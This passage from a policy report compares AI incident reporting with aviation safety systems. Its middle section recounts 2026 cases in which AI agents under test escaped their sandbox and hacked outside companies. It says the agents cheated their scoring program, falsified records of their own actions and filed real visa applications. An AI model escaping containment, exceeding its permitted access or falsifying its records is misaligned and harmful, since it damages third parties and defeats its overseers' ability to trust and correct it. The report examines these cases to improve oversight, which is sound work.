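Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the law takes effect in January 2027 and its safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028. They mention no delay for incident reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes the reports in a list that opens with the 2028 date. All three states also have a faster route for emergencies. In California and Illinois, for instance, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

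In Illinois, both AI developers and members of the public can report incidents, and a report can be very short. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. That may be enough to alert the state, but other developers would need to know the cause to prevent a similar incident.

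California exempts the reports from its public records law, and EU officials must protect the trade secrets they receive. These rules keep a company's information from the public and its competitors, whereas ASRS keeps the reporter's name from the regulator.

The US federal government has no equivalent law, but in October 2026 three of its agencies published voluntary guidance that covers near misses. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and companies can report both. These definitions are much closer to aviation's than those in the state laws are.

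### An international format without an international system

Reports are hard to combine if each government asks for different information. The OECD tried to solve this in February 2025 with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. A report would describe the event, the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD's definitions also distinguish an incident, which causes harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident, so the framework can also cover near misses.

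The OECD's framework gives AI incident reports a common format, roughly as ICAO's does for aircraft accident reports. But ICAO's members also have a treaty, national investigators and decades of practice in sending one another reports. The OECD's framework creates no duty to report, and a government that adopts it still has to decide who must report, who may read the reports and who will investigate.

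Wei and Heim describe a possible next step for AI, an international reporting system like the International Atomic Energy Agency's for nuclear incidents. The agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they can join its international one. The national systems filter out local problems and pass on those with lessons for other countries. An AI version would currently have few national systems to draw on, and the reporting systems in the United States belong to individual states. The Future Society (2026) organised international talks in Athens on how to build on the OECD's work and what institutions countries would need to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents.

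### How the AI schemes compare with ASRS

| Feature | ASRS | EU AI Act | State laws | OECD framework | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | Yes, NASA | No, regulators | No, state agencies | No recipient of its own | Partly, an industry-led body |
| Protection for the reporter | Penalty waiver for inadvertent violations | None for companies | None for companies | None | No legal protection |
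| Near misses | Yes | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Yes, as hazards | Yes, certain kinds |
| Identity removed | Yes | No | Only in California's public summaries | Depends on who uses it | Reports confidential |
| Independent analysis | Yes, by NASA | Not required | Not required | No | Planned |
| Lessons sent back to industry | Alerts, bulletins and a public database | No routine duty | Annual summaries in California | Helps others compare incidents | Planned |

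The AI laws look more like aviation's mandatory accident reporting than like ASRS. That is a sensible place to start, since a government needs to know if an AI system has killed someone. SAFE is the closest match to ASRS, but it is still a draft and no public body backs it.

### Why a company is not a pilot

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA usually has a licence and a livelihood to lose. Pilots are also on board, so they have a strong reason to fly safely whether or not the FAA penalizes them. If the FAA waives a suspension for an honest mistake, the public loses little and gains the information.

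A company decides how much to spend on safety, and it makes more money if it spends too little. It may employ lawyers to work out which events to report and how to describe them. If reporting brought immunity, a company could knowingly release a risky model and send in a report whenever something went wrong. Aviation tries to prevent this by denying immunity for deliberate violations, but it is harder to tell whether a company with thousands of employees acted deliberately than whether one pilot did.

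ASRS also does not stop an injured passenger from suing the airline. An AI reporting system that copied ASRS faithfully would protect an engineer who reported accidentally giving a model too much access, but customers could still sue the company.

Removing names from reports would also be less effective in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report about a misread chart could have come from almost any of them. There are so few leading AI developers that a detailed account of a model's escape from a test might identify the company even without its name.

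The better aviation precedent for a company is the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline or manufacturer that finds an inadvertent violation can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency learns of it from another source, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA knows who made the report and checks that the fix is made. A similar program for AI would need a regulator with enough technical staff to judge the fix.

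### Would protection shield companies from liability?

Critics of no-blame reporting for AI worry that companies would use it to escape responsibility. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that AI developers are already hard to hold liable because outsiders can see little of their safety measures, testing and governance, and it calls for more documentation. Commenting on Accascina's article, Justin Flores argued that it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to grant AI companies immunity after a series of breakouts. He added that air traffic controllers can see many violations without a report, whereas the public often depends on AI companies to volunteer the evidence.

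Copying the ban on using Aviation Safety Reporting System reports as evidence would be risky for AI. When the FAA can't use a report, it may still have radar data, but an AI company holds nearly all the records of what its model did. If reporting an incident made those records unusable in court, victims might have no other way to prove their case.

Supporters of protection reply that companies will otherwise report as little as they can. Hoefer notes that a candid report might show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also cite research suggesting that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*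 therefore recommends a liability safe harbour for developers who join a reporting scheme.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the penalties matters. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business if it became known, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will come out anyway. If the law imposes a fine of F for failing to report, then on average:

cost of silence = 0.1 × ($10 million + F)

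If the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois, staying silent has an expected cost of $1.1 million, while reporting costs $10 million. The fine would have to exceed $90 million before reporting became cheaper. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is high enough for a large developer, since it comes to $900 million on a turnover of $30 billion. Many companies would report anyway because they care about their reputations and about obeying the law, but the state fines are too small to be of much use to an employee trying to persuade a reluctant manager to report.

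Reporting rules can produce useful results even without protecting those who report. Wei and Heim describe a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting made companies more careful. The study also shows that companies use gaps in definitions. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key.

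The case for protecting companies that report is stronger for near misses than for incidents that hurt people. A government could require reports of actual harm without offering any immunity, and reduce regulatory fines for companies that promptly disclose and fix a near miss. Victims should still be able to sue and to obtain the underlying records. Wei and Heim find that a single system rarely achieves both learning and accountability, so the two kinds of report would probably need to go to different bodies. Kara recommends testing safe harbours in a pilot, which makes sense because nobody yet knows how much more AI companies would report if they were protected. The failure of the railway scheme suggests that protection alone may not be enough.

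### Whistleblowers as a partial substitute

A government can also make it riskier for companies not to report incidents by protecting employees who do. In the example above, a company facing a $1 million fine would find reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 91 per cent. A whistleblower law alone is unlikely to raise the chance that far, but it would help, especially if the fines were larger.

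Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose violations of its law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. California has similar rules, but its specific protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

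Whistleblower laws protect someone who exposes an employer's wrongdoing, whereas ASRS is mainly for people reporting problems they saw or caused in ordinary work. Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent the wrong password and it nearly deletes a customer's records. The company may have broken no law, so those laws might not apply. The engineer could still lose their job for the mistake, so they have a reason to keep quiet.

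A developer could deal with that itself by promising not to punish honest mistakes, as airlines do in their internal programmes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends such protected channels for organisations that use AI, along with routines for turning staff reports into new tests and better instructions.

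## The AI agent breaches of 2026 as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. The agents injured no one, but this was one of the first publicly known attacks by AI models on another company. California and the EU both already had reporting rules in force.

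### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and began breaking into outside services.

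In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they also got into four other public services. Later in July, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

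### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage that the agents caused. Testing later resumes |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
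| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood, publish reports |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

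In 1974, United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA. OpenAI's communication failure was internal, as the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some early signs. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

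Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. OpenAI was prompt by that measure, going public the day after it made the connection, but the first warning had come about eight weeks earlier. If the law had covered near misses and the team had recognised the warning as one, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, several weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. NASA's ten-day limit for pilots partly addresses this problem because it runs from the date they knew or should have known about a violation.

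### What the investigators could and could not examine

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages and the METR and Redwood report is 91. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers within hours of starting the message board. The agents expected that the scoring program might detect their cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they expected. News reports had instead described the agents as trying to steal the answers, and a developer who believed those reports might try to prevent another breach by hiding the answers better.

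The investigators also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The changes they saw were small, and the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. Even so, AI investigators cannot assume that an agent's records are unaltered, the way air accident investigators normally can with a flight recorder.

**OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation.** The investigation concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

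These limits excluded the question of why the warning in May had so little effect. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. In September, outside security researchers found that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face weeks before the main breach, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). Much of that activity would have fallen outside the week that METR and Redwood studied most closely.

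According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They could then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work.

### How California and the EU responded

California officials have confirmed that OpenAI did not have to report the breach to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

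This seems a fair reading of a law that is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. The law also covers some deceptive behaviour by models, but KQED reports that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Snow testified 16 days before the best evidence about deception became public, when METR and Redwood reported that the agents had falsified records. Even with that evidence, the exclusion might have led him to the same answer.

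Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack, and OpenAI has called on the state to strengthen the law.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, according to GovAI and to Fischer and Presta. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

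On 31 July, European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

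GovAI is right that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, but the rules allow something close to one. The AI Office can demand information and fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can also interview company staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people.

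The EU system therefore worked better than California's, because a regulator heard about the breach and had the power to ask for more information. But the detailed lessons that other developers could use came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood, which published them voluntarily.

The public may learn little from a mandatory report, as the EU's handling of a separate case shows. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires.

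### Other breaches, and 20 visa applications

OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted at least one other developer to check its records. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had also escaped a test environment and gained access to three outside organisations. Aviation alerts serve the same purpose, since they let airlines check for a problem that another airline has found. In this case the warning spread because Hugging Face and OpenAI went public, not through a reporting system.

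Other incidents took longer to come out.

| Incident | How it came out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki in the spring | Outside investigators found it, and Reuters reported it in September |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics site | OpenAI waited a month after discovering it, then emailed a general public inbox |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests | Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
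| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

OpenAI apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Aviation rules avoid that delay with a short first report and a fuller one later.

In October Anthropic disclosed the case that most resembles an ordinary aviation report. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

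A pilot who strays into restricted airspace without endangering anyone might send NASA a similar report. The model's error did no damage, but the same weakness could cause serious harm if a model acted on a real system instead of a practice one at a bank or a hospital. If Anthropic had caught and fixed the problem in May, it could have prevented the applications in August.

The case does not fit neatly into the official categories. Hoefer thinks it looks like a "control incident" under the US guidance of October 2026, because the model crossed a limit that its operator had set. In aviation, people would probably call it a near miss or a minor violation. An agency that counted only harm would miss it.

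Anthropic received no legal protection for coming forward, and Philadelphia's police publicly criticised it for the delay over the false tip. The criticism was reasonable, but a company that expects such criticism may choose not to report a harmless error that outsiders are unlikely to find.

### What Washington set up

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures within days. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

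The task force said companies "must" report breakouts, but Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires them to. The process would also send reports to a defence official. NASA won pilots' trust partly because it had no use for their reports except research. AI companies may find it harder to believe the same of a defence department, which has its own military interest in their models.

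The day after that meeting, the National Security Agency and two civilian agencies, the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published their voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, they ask developers to:

- preserve the evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause
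- write a report on the incident and strengthen controls before restarting the system

The practices also distinguish a model that crosses a limit on its own from one that an attacker has manipulated. Both might break into the same server, but the first requires changes to training or supervision, while the second requires better defences against attackers.

These steps would have helped with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI restarted its tests after the July outage without understanding how the agents had been communicating. Tamper-resistant logs would make it harder for agents to falsify their records.

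### What GovAI would change

GovAI published seven recommendations in September. The table sets each one beside something that happened in 2026.

| Recommendation | The problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI saw agents reach the internet weeks before the breach |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | California's law did not apply to OpenAI's test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine |
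| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI took responsibility |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents had falsified some records |
| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Several disclosures came weeks or months late |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's planned repairs were outside the investigators' scope |

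The first two would probably have made the most difference, since they would have turned the May warning into a report. Anthropic's review somewhat eases the Frontier Model Forum's worry that broad rules would overwhelm officials. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and initially reported break-ins at three organisations, few enough for a small agency to handle, although it later found other kinds of unintended action.

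Identifying agents may be the hardest recommendation to carry out. An agent that ignores its limits may also hide any label that identifies it. Developers could instead keep secure records of the connections their agents make and check those records when a victim asks. That would have let Hugging Face find out sooner who had attacked it, if it knew which companies to ask.

### The case for an investigation board

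In September, experts called for a new federal agency to investigate such breakouts, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The NTSB is the obvious model. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation.

A congressional inquiry could start sooner than a new agency could. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX exposed failures at both Boeing and the FAA. Members of Congress have so far had little success getting key records from OpenAI, but committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees from January 2027. A congressional inquiry is a poor substitute for a permanent board, though, because the majority party chooses what to investigate and may lose interest after one hearing.

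There are several reasons to doubt that a board would work well for AI.

An AI investigation board might be too slow. The NTSB spent a year investigating the January 2025 collision near Washington, and by the time an AI board finished a similar investigation, the developer might have replaced the model several times. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower first inquiry could publish the basic facts quickly. Air accident investigators similarly issue a preliminary report, usually within about a month.

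Publishing a board's findings could also help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But Hugging Face's own post-mortem included lines of code and evidence from its systems, so publication is possible. A board could hold back technical details until the affected companies had fixed the flaws.

Companies might also be less candid with a board if plaintiffs could use its findings in court. A rule like the one that keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages claims would help, and victims could still use the underlying records.

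Nobody can fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so the most fundamental objection to an investigation board is that it might never find the cause of an incident. But much of what went wrong at OpenAI was more ordinary, and a board could establish it from documents and interviews, as the NTSB did with the FAA's inaction before the TWA crash. The company gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, did not run its monitors on the test and failed to pass on a warning.

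Finally, a government could put pressure on a board. President Trump removed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025. Fixed terms and published evidence would help protect a board's independence but cannot guarantee it.

### What an aviation investigator would have had

| | METR and Redwood | EU AI Office | NTSB after an air crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to obtain evidence | Only what OpenAI agreed to provide | Can demand information and access to models | Can issue subpoenas |
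| Independence | Unpaid, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact | Independent of the company, but also its regulator | Independent of the company and the regulator |
| Published findings | Yes, after OpenAI's review | Not required | Yes, with the evidence |
| Tracked recommendations | Repairs were out of scope | Can check compliance with the Act | Records whether each recommendation has led to action |

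Legal power matters most when a company would rather not answer questions. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders in early and giving them many transcripts. But an NTSB investigator would not have needed OpenAI's permission to look into what happened in May and June or to ask managers why testing had resumed.

Staff also need to feel safe talking to investigators. On about 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they believe their outside contacts were part of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), which people who help AI whistleblowers co-wrote, cites the firings as evidence against self-policing. The public facts do not settle who is right, but either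 way, other employees may be more cautious about speaking to evaluators. An investigation board could require employees to testify, so they would not have to guess how much their employer wanted them to share.

Tracking recommendations is less dramatic but might prevent more incidents. The US Department of Transportation must reply to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, and the board keeps a public record of whether it is satisfied with the response. OpenAI has made specific promises since the breach. For example, it expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A year later, an investigation board could ask how often staff had met this expectation and publish the answer.

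## What governments took from aviation in AI declarations

Governments signed a series of international declarations on AI between 2023 and 2025, while researchers and companies were proposing to copy parts of the aviation system. None of the main declarations mentions aviation. The signatories supported safety testing and, less often, incident reporting. They did not agree to certify countries or models, to accept one another's approvals, or to protect people who report mistakes. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but their arrangement is more like a crisis hotline than like aviation's reporting systems.

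### What the documents contain

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) in Britain. The same week, the G7, a group of large democracies, issued the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes.

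At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement on safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published all three documents under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies made separate promises in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which the policy database AGORA reproduces. China signed none of the government documents, although the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the company commitments.

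In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in general. The Paris summit followed in February 2025. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

The table shows whether these documents contain six features of the aviation system, with the closest passages.

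| Feature | In the documents? | Closest passages |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of aviation or ICAO | No | Seoul leaders named other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe |
| Certification of countries | No | Bletchley: approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" |
| Certification of models | No | Bletchley: "safety testing". Hiroshima: "independent external testing measures". Seoul ministers: "credible external evaluations". Seoul companies: "independent third-party evaluators" |
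| Mutual recognition | No | Hiroshima: "interoperable international technical standards". Seoul leaders: "interoperability between AI governance frameworks". Paris: "coordination in international governance" |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Hiroshima: "reporting of incidents". Seoul leaders: "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". Seoul companies: "reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" |
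| Protection for reporters | No | Hiroshima: reporting should "safeguard intellectual property rights" |

The AI declarations leave out most of ICAO's methods as well as the word "aviation". The missing methods matter more, since governments could copy ICAO's methods without naming it. The Paris statement does include the word "audit", but only in a list of projects that a new initiative for public-interest AI would support. It doesn't provide for anyone to audit governments' oversight of AI, as ICAO audits governments' oversight of aviation.

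### Testing without a certificate

The testing described in the Hiroshima code closely resembles part of aircraft certification. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, use both their own testers and independent ones, and document the results. But no authority has to examine those results and decide whether the release can go ahead, so the developer is like a manufacturer that conducts the test flights and then approves its own aircraft.

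The companies in Seoul made a stronger promise. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to meet a limit set by the regulator.

The ministers in Seoul planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The Council of the European Union circulated a near-final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), three days before the summit. That text commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there,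 but says much more about access to AI, energy use and jobs. A regulator that wanted to certify models would still have had no international agreement on which results should stop a release.

"Interoperability", which appears in both the leaders' and the ministers' statements from Seoul, also falls well short of mutual recognition. Two countries can use the same test, but either can still make a foreign developer repeat it or draw a different conclusion from the same score. The AI declarations set no minimum standards and, unlike the Chicago Convention, do not require countries to accept each other's findings.

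### Incident reporting without protection for the reporter

The Hiroshima code covers incidents more fully than the other documents. It calls on developers to share information with one another and, where appropriate, with public authorities about security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This is broad enough to include near misses, because a company can discover a dangerous capability before it has hurt anyone. But the code does not set a deadline for reports, name a body to receive them, or explain what should happen after a company sends one.

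Under the code, companies should also consider bounties and prizes for outsiders who find flaws, but these don't help employees who are afraid to admit their own mistakes. The code's section on sharing incidents expressly protects only intellectual property. The companies in Seoul similarly reserved the right to keep sensitive commercial information from the public, although they promised to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

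In Seoul, governments listed the monitoring of harms and incidents among the steps that their cooperation "may include". The Paris statement had a different purpose and does not mention incidents. Governments were still working on incident reporting through a technical body, the OECD, which published its common format for AI incident reports in the same month as the Paris summit.

### New Delhi and the United Nations

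India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits' names reflected their changing emphasis, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi meeting focused on spreading the benefits of AI, particularly to developing countries. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives.

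The United Nations created two permanent bodies that its members had agreed on in the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that the dialogue, a forum where governments and others can discuss AI, formally opened on 25 September 2025, when the Secretary-General was also inviting candidates for the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

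Unlike ICAO, neither body writes standards or audits states. The panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments, much like the scientific body that Hausenloy and Dennis recommended. It could still help a future standard-setter. Countries will struggle to agree on a limit for a capability if they disagree about how dangerous it is, and a panel with members from many countries may narrow that disagreement.

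### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China moved faster than the UN, but on a much narrower question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House later that week.

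The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments would also hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

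Some people have made the fairly good comparison between the channel and the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing broke into an American power company, American officials might think that China's military had attacked. A quick message from Beijing could correct them and help the power company shut the agent out. Washington could send the same kind of message if an American agent did something similar in China.

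Aviation's reporting systems are mainly for learning from small errors. The US–China channel would carry only reports of serious incidents between the two governments, so a harmless near miss would probably never be reported through it. Developers in Britain or India would hear about an incident only if one of the two governments told them. A government using the channel would also have to admit a failure to its main rival, whereas pilots report to a neutral agency. Either side might stay silent to avoid revealing what its models can do or how badly it secures them.

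Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention is a closer comparison. After an accident or serious incident, the state where it happened has to notify the other states involved, such as the one that registered the aircraft and the one that designed it. The annex specifies who must receive the notice and what it should contain, and an investigation follows. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

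Two further gaps remain. First, a government can pass on only what it knows, and American developers have no clear federal duty to report incidents, so the US government could have nothing to send even if the channel were staffed day and night. Second, neither side can check the other's account. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, and no agreed investigator exists to contradict it.

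Trade officials have run much of this work. Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, notes that the two countries' trade negotiators had become the main coordinators of their AI talks, and expects the talks to lean towards matters such as export controls. This helps in practice because the negotiators meet often and already know one another, but either side could hold up a safety measure to win a concession on chips or tariffs. ICAO keeps its technical work with a commission of aviation experts, which doesn't remove politics but gives the experts somewhere to agree on details.

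Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, treat the incident line as part of a wider effort to reduce risk. The habit their title calls for would help in a crisis, because officials who have exchanged minor reports for a year are more likely to believe an urgent one. The two governments might therefore do well to use the line for some near misses too, starting with cases that reveal little about either side's models.

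### Did the dialogue meet in November?

China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

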